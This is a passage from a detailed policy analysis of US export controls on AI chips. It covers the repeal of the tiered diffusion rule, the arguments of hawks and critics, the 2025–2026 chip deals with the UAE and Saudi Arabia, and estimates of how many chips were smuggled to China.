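BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. The first, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), listed 11 warning signs for sellers, including a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a large order to a residential address, and a data centre whose operator could not show that it had enough power and cooling. It also told sellers to be wary of a cloud company that could not confirm that none of its users were Chinese firms. BIS advised extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts can power roughly 7,000 H100s if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. BIS recommended site visits or independent audits but did not require them. The tiered rule, by contrast, would have required trusted buyers to count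 their chips twice a year and open their records to inspection.

The second document dealt with companies that train AI models for others. BIS (2025) warned that a cloud company's chip supplier might need a licence if it knew that the cloud company would train a model for a firm from an arms-embargoed country and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applied to Americans who helped with the training. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no rule.

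Lawyers and analysts disagreed about what the guidance changed. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* described a quiet expansion of the controls, because BIS could now more easily argue that a cloud company with Chinese customers should have known what they were doing. Jenner & Block considered the guidance "largely a restatement of existing policy". Jack Burnham, a China analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), feared a loosening, and wrote in FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the guidance allowed Americans to help train Chinese models. The guidance did threaten Americans with penalties for such help, but Burnham had a point about its limits, because BIS tied the threat to knowledge of a military or weapons use and left ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies largely alone.

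The third document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking American law. BIS reasoned that Huawei or its manufacturers had probably used American software or equipment without the necessary licence, and US rules forbid people to use a product if they know that it involved such a violation. The penalties include prison. Bean, in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, doubted that enforcement would be simple, but thought the warning might still discourage companies from working with Huawei. If it did, it would also weaken the senators' case against the caps, since foreign buyers would have had one fewer alternative to American chips.

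### Which controls remained

After the repeal, BIS returned to the controls in place in December 2024, as Miller & Chevalier explain. Exporters still needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and for companies from arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated. BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, the security conditions for trusted buyers and the control on model weights. A company in Malaysia, India or Poland with no known Chinese connection could again order any number of chips without a licence.

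The repeal also cast doubt on an older control. The tiered rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether that requirement had gone too. Rosenbaum and Levitt report that BIS answered only on 31 May 2026, confirming that the requirement had applied all along. Two days later John Moolenaar praised the administration for closing a "loophole", in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), though in BIS's view there had been none. BIS's guidance of May 2025 had also told sellers to find out where a customer's parent company was based, so a careful exporter had good reason to keep applying for licences, but leaving the question open for a year gave others an excuse not to.

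### The hawks' argument

Different hawks emphasise different parts of the argument about the gap. Put together in its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. Computing power gives a state strategic capability.
2. A seller cannot easily follow a chip after delivery.
3. Buyers who cannot get chips in one country turn to the least guarded country that still has them.
4. Nobody can recall the chips that sellers deliver during a gap in the controls.
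5. Washington does not have enough officials to negotiate and police a separate deal with every country.

If these are all true, repealing a worldwide rule without a strong substitute helps AI capability spread to governments that Washington regards as dangerous.

#### Compute and strategic capability

Two hawkish organisations made this case to BIS on 29 April 2025. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), a comment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, called compute "America's most defensible advantage". Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made the argument more fully. It started from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as their size, training data and training compute increase. It then quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who described the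 chip embargo as the company's main constraint and estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much compute as American ones for the same results.

Anthropic also relied on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Since late 2021, the compute behind leading American models had grown about fivefold a year and the compute behind Chinese models about threefold. At those rates the ratio between them grows by two-thirds each year, and is about 4.6 times as large after three years:

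(5 ÷ 3)³ ≈ 4.6

This supports the claim that China was short of compute, but is weaker evidence that export controls caused the shortage. The slowdown began in late 2021, almost a year before the first broad controls on AI chips. Liang's complaint suggests that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but the company's success shows that a Chinese developer could get close to the frontier anyway. Anthropic answered that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls applied to them.

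Strong evidence shows that compute helps developers build better models, but how much a lead in compute is worth to a state is a judgement. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by 2027 and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. Smith and Burack (2025), two analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a more modest claim in *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*. They conceded that people often violate export controls and that controls lose their effect over time, but argued that they could slow China for at least a few years while the most important breakthroughs were happening.

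#### Following a chip after delivery

Smith and Burack were particularly worried about shell companies, which Chinese buyers could use to open data centres in countries that still had access to American chips. Anthropic argued that only a global licence requirement could deal with them, because a seller who doesn't need a licence to export chips to Malaysia has little reason to tell the government who the buyer is.

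BIS's guidance supports the factual part of this premise. Most of the checks it recommended were forms, certificates and written assurances, which a smuggler can fake. The number of chips smuggled as a result is harder to estimate, and hawks did not always choose good examples. Anthropic cited a scheme that sent 53,000 American chips to China for $12 million. That is about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so these cannot have been data-centre AI chips.

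Better technology could also weaken this premise. Smith and Burack pointed to the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. If officials could reliably tell that a chip had left Malaysia, they would have less need to license every large sale there in advance.

#### Moving to the least guarded country

The Carnegie Endowment, which accepts only part of the hawks' case, gives the clearest account of this premise. It compared regional controls to "whack-a-mole" because smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls and would probably move again if Washington restricted that region.

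The sequence fits this explanation but does not prove it. Smuggling may have grown everywhere as demand in China rose, and investigators may have noticed it in Southeast Asia because they had begun to look there. Later events give the prediction some support. Carnegie had named Latin America as a possible next route, and Brazil was one of the five countries BIS added to its licence list in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that all five presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

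Regional controls can still help even if smugglers move to other countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that smuggling adds 10 percent to the price of a chip if it goes through Malaysia and 15 percent if it goes through India. Closing the Malaysian route then makes smuggled chips about 5 percent more expensive. A worldwide rule works better because it raises the cost of every route, but it also puts paperwork on buyers in dozens of countries where nobody smuggles chips. People who agree about how smugglers behave can still disagree about how much of that burden is worth accepting.

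#### Chips delivered during a gap

CNAS warned that even a short pause could "open the floodgates for chip stockpiling and smuggling". Anthropic wanted the tiered rule to stay in force, with its deadlines unchanged, while officials worked on any revision. As evidence, it cited orders for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth before the Trump administration restricted the chip in spring 2025, compared with $12 billion worth delivered in all of 2024.

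This is good evidence that Chinese buyers stock up when they expect a restriction. But they could buy H20s legally and directly from Nvidia. A buyer that has to hide behind a shell company in another country would find it much harder to hoard chips on that scale. Any restriction announced in advance creates the same incentive to stockpile, including the tiered rule itself, which gave companies four months to prepare. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) reported that Chinese firms were already stockpiling aggressively before the May deadline. The repeal therefore prolonged stockpiling that had begun under the rule's own timetable.

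The premise is physically correct, since American officials cannot retrieve a server from Shenzhen, but Washington has more legal options. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the replacement rule a foreign data centre may need permission for chips it has already installed if it starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. That may well restrain an owner who wants to buy more American chips, but it does nothing about chips that have already reached China.

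Chips also lose value relative to newer ones. Anthropic noted that the power of AI chips had doubled about every two years, so a chip that got past the controls in 2025 would be about half as powerful as a new one in 2027. This offers some reassurance to people who expect a long competition, but not to hawks who think the next two years will decide the outcome.

#### One deal at a time

Without a general rule, the US government would have to settle the terms for each important buyer separately, and the Carnegie Endowment doubted that it could. Even the G42 deal had taken months, and the Biden administration never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can review a licence application, and each can vote to refuse it or add conditions. If their staff disagree, the dispute goes to more senior officials and can, in theory,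 reach the president. Carnegie said that applying this procedure to thousands of requests without a general policy was "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". Bean, who is not a hawk either, added that somebody would also have to enforce the terms of every deal.

The staff shortage is real, but it supports the hawks' conclusion only if overworked officials approve too many exports. If they approve too few, fewer chips leave the country, which mainly hurts American exporters. Carnegie thought both outcomes were possible. The shortage would have affected the tiered rule as well, because BIS would have had to vet companies, review their chip counts and negotiate security agreements with governments. CNAS recognised the problem and urged officials to design any revised rule around what they could enforce.

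#### From China to other governments

Burnham, at FDD, concluded fairly cautiously that the repeal would "likely" let China exploit existing gaps. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, went further, warning in the committee's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025) that the danger lay partly in "who the Chinese are willing to share these immense capabilities with". A later letter, excerpted in the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, alleged that Beijing had repeatedly passed technology and weapons to Russia, Iran and armed groups allied with them.

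This adds another premise, a judgement about Beijing's intentions. Past transfers show that China is willing to arm its partners, but they are weaker evidence that it would give away scarce AI chips. That scarcity does not apply to copies of a finished model, which cost almost nothing to make.

### Replies to the argument

Critics of the tiered rule can reply that BIS never enforced it, so repealing it removed no working barrier. The table illustrates this argument with orders for H100s.

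| Order | Before and after the repeal | Under the tiered rule, had BIS enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 for a Malaysian company with no known Chinese ties | No licence | Licence, counted towards the country cap |
| 100,000 for the same company | No licence | Only with national status as a trusted buyer |
| 1,000 for an Emirati company | Licence | No licence, but advance notice to BIS |
| 1,000 for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Licence | Licence |

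Sellers could do the same things in June 2025 as in April, so the repeal did not loosen any control then in force. For small orders in the Gulf, it even kept in place a stricter control than the tiered rule would have imposed. But the hawks' argument does not depend on the rule having taken effect. If the rule would have stopped 20,000 chips from reaching a shell company in Malaysia, cancelling it two days before the deadline let those chips through, just as cancelling it two days afterwards would have. The disagreement is about how well the rule would have worked, which nobody can observe because it never took effect.

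Another reply is that the older licence requirements remained. They did, so the repeal neither opened the Chinese market nor gave Gulf buyers unlimited access. But Southeast Asia, where hawks expected most of the diversion, had no general licence requirement before the repeal. The older requirements also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which Smith and Burack described as an entire industry built by Western firms.

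The strongest reply is that the United States needs its partners' help to enforce the controls, and a government that resents its place in the middle tier may be slow to give it. To prove that a company in Malaysia is a front, for example, American officials need Malaysian police, customs officers and company records. Bean noted that India and the United States had agreed in February 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centres, which made the cap on India look absurd. Some hawks accepted part of this criticism. CNAS acknowledged that the rule had caused substantial concern among partners, and Burnham thought its rigidity would have held back allies' own AI industries.

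Any estimate of how much cooperation Washington would have lost is a judgement. BIS gave no example of a government that had withheld help because of its tier. Hawks can also argue that the prospect of a higher cap gave governments a reason to cooperate, though a higher cap would have meant little to Poland, which wanted recognition as an ally.

### Carnegie's four options

Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment set out four policies that could follow the tiered rule. It opposed a simple repeal but was just as worried that Washington might control too much.

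| Option | What Washington would do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Revised tiers | Keep three groups, but move more partners into the top one and tighten the small-order limit | Complicated to run, and some countries still feel left out |
| American monopoly | Require licences almost everywhere, including for close allies, and refuse most large orders | Lost markets, too little electricity at home, and less help from allies in restricting China |
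| Repeal without replacement | Return to the 2024 controls, or drop all controls outside the arms-embargoed countries | Continued smuggling, lost leverage, and data centres moving abroad |
| Separate deals | Trade chips for concessions, one country at a time | Valuable technology sold too cheaply, or a backlog that stops exports |

Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that Chinese chip factories need, and both had joined the United States in restricting its sale to China. If Washington refused them AI chips, they might stop cooperating or even relax their own controls. Carnegie thought that in the worst case, Chinese chipmakers would then catch up quickly and China would depend much less on smuggled American chips.

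Carnegie preferred revised tiers but judged a return to the 2024 controls to be "far from the worst outcome" in the short term, provided officials used the time to write something better. The administration combined that return with separate deals for large buyers, and the interim period lasted 18 months.

### What hawks wanted from a replacement

Few hawks asked for the old rule back unchanged. Their proposals before and after the repeal amount to six tests for a substitute:

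- **No gap.** The existing controls stay in force until the new ones are ready (Anthropic).
- **Third countries.** Shell companies cannot escape review simply by choosing a country without a licence requirement (Anthropic).
- **Limits on the largest buyers.** No country can use American chips to overtake the United States. CNAS named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as the countries that might.
- **Remote access.** Chinese companies cannot train the most advanced models on rented chips. CNAS suggested that cloud companies check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute.
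- **Conditions for buyers.** Access depends on how well customers protect the technology, for instance by screening foreign investment and aligning their export controls with America's (FDD).
- **Enforcement.** BIS gets enough money and staff to check what happens after a sale (Anthropic).

The administration failed the first test on the day it announced the repeal. The other tests were still open, and hawks partly disagreed about them. Burnham would have let customers who met the security conditions buy freely, while CNAS wanted something like a cap on the UAE and Saudi Arabia even if they behaved well. CNAS also wanted small orders to remain easy, but Anthropic thought the limit for such orders, 1,700 H100s worth about $40 million, was high enough to help smugglers.

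Some opponents of the tiered rule also wanted a quick replacement. In *Alford Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI*, the Republican congressman Alford (2025) argued that the old rule would have helped China win, but urged Lutnick to replace it quickly so that American companies would know which rules applied to them. By then President Trump had travelled to the Gulf and announced chip sales worth tens of billions of dollars to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the two countries that CNAS had most wanted to limit.

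## The Gulf agreements, May 2025 to 2026

The deals that Trump announced in the Gulf in May 2025 were outlines. They gave large round numbers for chips and electricity but left the security terms for officials to settle later. For more than a year, the United States licensed only a small part of what Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates planned to buy. Then, in July 2026, it stopped requiring licences for the main Emirati buyer.

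### What the two countries planned

The UAE and the United States plan a 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, estimated that this was enough power for 2.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At full size, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies, and Nvidia is to supply its GB300, a Blackwell model. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a CNAS report, describes a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

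Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched that same month. Humain first ordered 18,000 Blackwell chips and planned for several hundred thousand over five years, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In November 2025 it raised the plan to as many as 600,000 over three years, while also expanding into the United States. Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* adds that Amazon would manage up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned a data centre there of more than 500 megawatts. These plans were not firm, and Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years.

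David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the Emirati deal by citing two of its terms. American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute", and the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. The administration also promised "robust US security standards" but published few details. In an August 2026 letter, two House Democrats were still asking the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

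### What Washington licensed and what arrived

Officials delayed the Emirati chips almost immediately. In July 2025 Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42 itself. But on 19 November the department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Earlier that day, Humain had announced its plan for 600,000 chips, about 17 times the number authorised for it.

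Humain's chief executive said in December that the first Nvidia chips had arrived. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that chips would reach the UAE within two months, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The Emirati ambassador in Washington did not confirm the first delivery until 8 May, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Neither the ambassador nor Humain said how many chips had been delivered.

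Construction in Abu Dhabi has also moved more slowly than Peng's forecast of 200 to 500 megawatts added every quarter. In October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were "almost finished", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the 35,000 GB300s licensed for G42 in November would need 70 megawatts, just over a third of that first phase.

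That limit ended on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the group for close export control partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Most companies in the UAE still need a licence for advanced AI chips, but the UAE government, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) no longer do. BIS set no limit on quantity for any of them. Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade, and Humain still depends on licences.

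| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 500,000 chips a year and a 5-gigawatt campus | Up to 600,000 chips over three years |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Change in July 2026 | No licence needed for approved buyers | None |
| First confirmed delivery | May 2026, no number given | December 2025, no number given |
| Progress by autumn 2026 | First 200 megawatts almost finished | Cloud services running on Nvidia and AMD chips |

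TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) is the source for the Saudi services in the last row. In October 2026, Humain agreed with Nvidia to install about 6,000 more Blackwell chips from the end of the year and 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027. The Vera Rubin part still needs final agreements. Both parts together total about 27,000 chips, compared with the 600,000 Humain plans.

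### The plans beside the 50,000-chip cap

The tiered rule would have capped the UAE and Saudi Arabia at 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. CSIS's conversion of the cap into newer chips implies that a GB300 counts for roughly 60,000 TPP.

- G42's November licence: 35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100 million TPP, or 2.7 times the three-year cap.
- One year of planned Emirati imports, if all were GB300s: 500,000 × 60,000 = 30,000 million TPP, or 38 times the cap.

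If the imports were H100s, one year's worth would be 10 times the cap. Hawks were alarmed because the imports would far exceed the cap either way, but the cap is an imperfect comparison because it applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted. To gain national status, G42 would have had to satisfy BIS about its Chinese ties. With that status, it could have held about 71,000 GB300s by the end of 2026, twice what the November licence allowed. The full Emirati plan would have exceeded the higher limits too. If American companies took four-fifths of the imports, G42 would still receive 100,000 GB300s a year, and its allowance for 2027 would have been about 84,000 in total.

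Estimating how much of the world's AI compute this would give the Gulf requires rough assumptions. Suppose that the world had 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the total doubles or triples each year. Suppose also that a GB300 equals 2.5 H100s, which is closer to its advantage in ordinary training than the ratio of TPP scores is. For the full plans, suppose that the UAE imports 500,000 chips in each of 2026 and 2027 and that Humain installs 200,000 a year, all in Saudi Arabia.

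| | GB300s | H100-equivalents | World total | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 licences, at the end of 2026 | 70,000 | 175,000 | 30 to 45 million | 0.4 to 0.6% |
| Full plans, at the end of 2027 | 1.4 million | 3.5 million | 60 to 135 million | 3 to 6% |

The estimate leaves out chips that American companies already had in the Gulf, and it would be several times higher if world production stalled. Still, 3 to 6 percent is far too little to overtake the United States, and deliveries have fallen far behind the schedule the estimate assumed. The hawks have a stronger case about single sites, because developers train their largest models in a few very large clusters. The finished Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 6 million H100-equivalents, roughly 40 percent of the assumed world total for 2025.

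### Ties to Chinese companies

G42's links to China had worried Congress since early 2024. FDD (2025), citing the Financial Times, described allegations that G42 had transferred technology to Huawei, which passed it on for use in Chinese air-to-air missiles. According to Domino Theory, this happened during the Biden administration, and American intelligence officials believed the technology extended the missiles' range.

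In 2025, Commerce Department staff advised against relaxing the controls on the UAE, according to Mail.ru, a Russian news site summarising an investigation by *Politico*. The staff warned that G42 relied on systems that outsiders could enter, that it used Huawei equipment and services, and that executives at its Emirati partners had worked for or invested in Chinese technology firms. Senior officials, including BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, ignored the warnings.

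The claim about Huawei equipment conflicts with earlier reports that G42 had removed it by the end of 2024. The removal may have been incomplete, or the staff may have relied on older information. G42 also said it had sold its Chinese investments, but a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cites press accounts that it had moved them to a new investment firm. If so, the sale did little to change G42's relationship with the companies it had invested in.

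The missile allegation is the most serious of these because it involves technology reaching the Chinese military through G42 itself. But it rests on anonymous accounts of intelligence and concerns a period before G42 agreed to leave China. None of these accusations involves an AI chip delivered under the 2025 agreements. They justify inspecting G42 closely, but they are weaker evidence about what it has done since its main business came to depend on Washington.

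### A swing state with its own AI industry

A second worry is that a country with ties to both the United States and China could build its own advanced AI with American hardware and use it as it liked, even if no chip left the Gulf. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) describes the two countries as geopolitical swing states and calls the deals the largest spread of AI capability outside the United States and China so far. The UAE hosts American forces, but the Chinese air force announced in December 2025 that it would train there too.

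This was why CNAS had advised the administration in April 2025 to keep "cap-like restrictions" on the UAE and Saudi Arabia whatever it did with the rest of the tiered rule. Three months later, after the deals were announced, Egan took a softer line. The report recommended that Washington continue to build secure data centres with both countries, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States. The most advanced models would still be trained in America and its closest allies, and other partners would receive enough compute for less demanding work. Egan's summary of these recommendations has no numerical cap, so the advice depends on officials noticing in time that a partner is too close to overtaking the United States.

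With the 35,000 GB300s that the November licences allowed it, G42 could already have trained a model that Biden's officials thought sensitive enough to control. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would reach the tiered rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month. Leading developers had moved well past that threshold by 2026, so G42 could not have reached the frontier with them alone. Talent is also a limit, since engineers who can train a leading model are scarce and CFR lists them among the things the Gulf lacks.

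CEPA warned that if the United States could not produce enough electricity at home, its AI companies might come to rely on Gulf data centres, giving the Saudis and Emiratis lasting influence over them. Senate Democrats complained that the deals would take chips away from American developers. The matching investment partly answers both points, since it would pay for data centres in the United States. But CNAS noted in 2026 that chip production had become the main constraint on building more compute, and Emirati money cannot quickly produce more chips.

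### Leverage before and after delivery

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) published *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* on 16 May 2025, the day Trump spoke with officials in Abu Dhabi. They proposed judging the deals by whether Trump had used America's considerable leverage to reduce the risks. Over the next year, the administration used some of that leverage. It licensed a limited batch of chips for G42 after the company gave security assurances, and could have withheld the next batch if G42 had broken them.

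The July 2026 rule ended that arrangement. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what the United States had received in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and a renewal of the UAE's May 2025 promise of matching investment. The bureau also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that the bureau keeps an export control officer there.

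Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* that help in a war is a reason to reward a partner but little evidence of how secure a data centre is. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the UAE is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export control regimes, and that it has long been a hub for smuggling controlled technology to China and the Middle East.

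Warren and other Democrats suspect that money influenced the decision. Companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, reportedly invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The investment is a reason to want the written security analysis that Warren requested in August, though it does not prove that anyone traded chips for it.

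Washington kept one form of leverage, because the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. Export control lawyers and other experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake, which it reportedly discussed in exploratory talks. If G42 only re-registers, the condition will have done nothing for security, because the same people would still run its facilities.

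The deadline gives BIS some influence over future shipments, but none over chips that arrive before April. It also does not apply to the Emirati government or the eight American companies. When another company seeks the same status, the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which can object to an ordinary licence. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 applications a year, so reducing its workload can hardly have been the main purpose.

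### Surveillance

Critics also fear that Gulf governments will use American chips to watch their own people. The Senate staff report cites an app that the Emirati government reportedly used to track its users' movements and conversations. The tiered rule would have barred trusted buyers from letting anyone use their chips for unlawful surveillance. The July 2026 rule, by contrast, lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence and with no expiry date. BIS's general restrictions on use still apply, but US officials no longer review each purchase before the chips are shipped.

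A limit on the number of chips would have done little about this. Running existing models to search phone records or recognise faces takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, and a few thousand could support a lot of surveillance in a country the size of the UAE. A government can also buy Chinese surveillance systems. Conditions on use would address the danger more directly, if Washington were willing to enforce them against a military partner.

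### The replies from Sacks and other supporters

Sacks's claim about ownership addresses part of the concern about China. An American cloud company decides who can rent its chips, records what customers do with them and faces prosecution in the United States if it breaks the rules. This protects against a Chinese customer, but less against a host government that wants to enter the data centre. The protection also depends on American companies holding most of the chips, and the November licences went to G42 and Humain. In Humain's October plan, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, but a customer that rents from Humain has less control than a company that runs the site.

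Supporters also argue that if Washington had refused, the Gulf states would have turned to China. Sacks wanted American technology to become the global standard "before our competitors can catch up". The argument is stronger in the Gulf than in most places, because Huawei was an important supplier to G42 until the Microsoft deal. But Huawei could not have supplied hundreds of thousands of comparable chips in 2025, and the Emirati ambassador now describes the UAE as "all in on American tech", which suggests that Washington could have asked for more.

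The third reply is that officials can check for diversion. A rack of AI servers is large and heavy, and an inspector can visit a known data centre and count what is there. Avellar and Grunewald partly agree in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and recommend keeping them for high-risk exports. Inspections suit a few very large sites in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh much better than hundreds of small buyers in Southeast Asia.

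Smugglers can still fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers set up dummy servers with copied serial numbers and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by testing whether the machines work. Measuring how long signals take to travel between a chip and nearby servers also shows roughly where the chip is, without a visit.

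Neither method shows who is using the chips. A Chinese company could rent compute in Abu Dhabi through a front company while every chip stayed in its rack and passed inspection. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the capacity a data centre sells with its customers' records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison as moderately effective, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. The claim that diversion can be checked is therefore fairly convincing for stolen hardware but much less so for remote access.

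### G42's assurance framework

G42's own proposal is aimed at this gap. In February 2026 the company announced its "intent to develop and implement" an assurance framework for the American chips in its data centres (The National, 2026). The framework would include security controls built into the data centres and close monitoring of how customers use the systems. MEXC reported that Jacob Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that American officials would get a "common operating picture" showing whether anyone was using the clusters improperly. The November approval depended on a related system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which the two governments jointly oversee, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026).

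If American officials can see the usage records directly, the framework goes further than the tiered rule's periodic reports and inspections. Its value depends on details such as whether G42 could alter the records before officials see them and how customers' ultimate owners are identified, since a record that names a shell company in Dubai is of little use if nobody checks who owns it.

The favourable accounts come from G42, the Emirati ambassador and American officials who support the partnership. None of these accounts cites an outside audit. According to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Core42's chief executive called some of the criticism inaccurate after the July rule and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. The Cipher Brief quotes John Moolenaar asking for "verifiable guardrails" when the deals were new, and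 CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* concluded that Washington still needed to formalise the deals' governance and oversight.

The Commerce staff's warnings are the closest thing to an independent assessment of G42's security, and they show why the company needed better controls. But the staff wrote them before the framework existed, so they cannot show whether the new controls work. An outside audit before April 2027 would give BIS better evidence for deciding whether to renew G42's approval.

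## Evidence that chips reach forbidden users, 2025 and 2026

Hawks most often cite evidence from Southeast Asia, not the Gulf. Smugglers allegedly sent tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and its neighbours, and Chinese companies also rented chips there, apparently legally. Courts have tested very little of this evidence, and the largest numbers are estimates.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

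In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), also from CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in during 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

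Grunewald and Fist relied on news reports of large smuggling deals and on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. The search found 132 listings for controlled chips, and the sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same chips. Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Their estimate came from a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain input and recorded the spread of the results. One part covered cloud companies that buy chips in bulk and secretly pass some of them on. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Those assumptions allow anywhere from 4,000 to 990,000 smuggled chips a year, so the range was bound to be wide. They gave this route only a 20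 percent chance of having mattered in 2024. The two largest allegations made public since then each concern a single bulk buyer, so if they are true, the paper underrated the route.

The newest full estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI blended two calculations, one starting from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells.

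The first calculation can be reproduced roughly by hand. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents: 141,000 from a case involving the server maker Super Micro, 111,000 from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and 30,000 from everything else. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro chips reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints:

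141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

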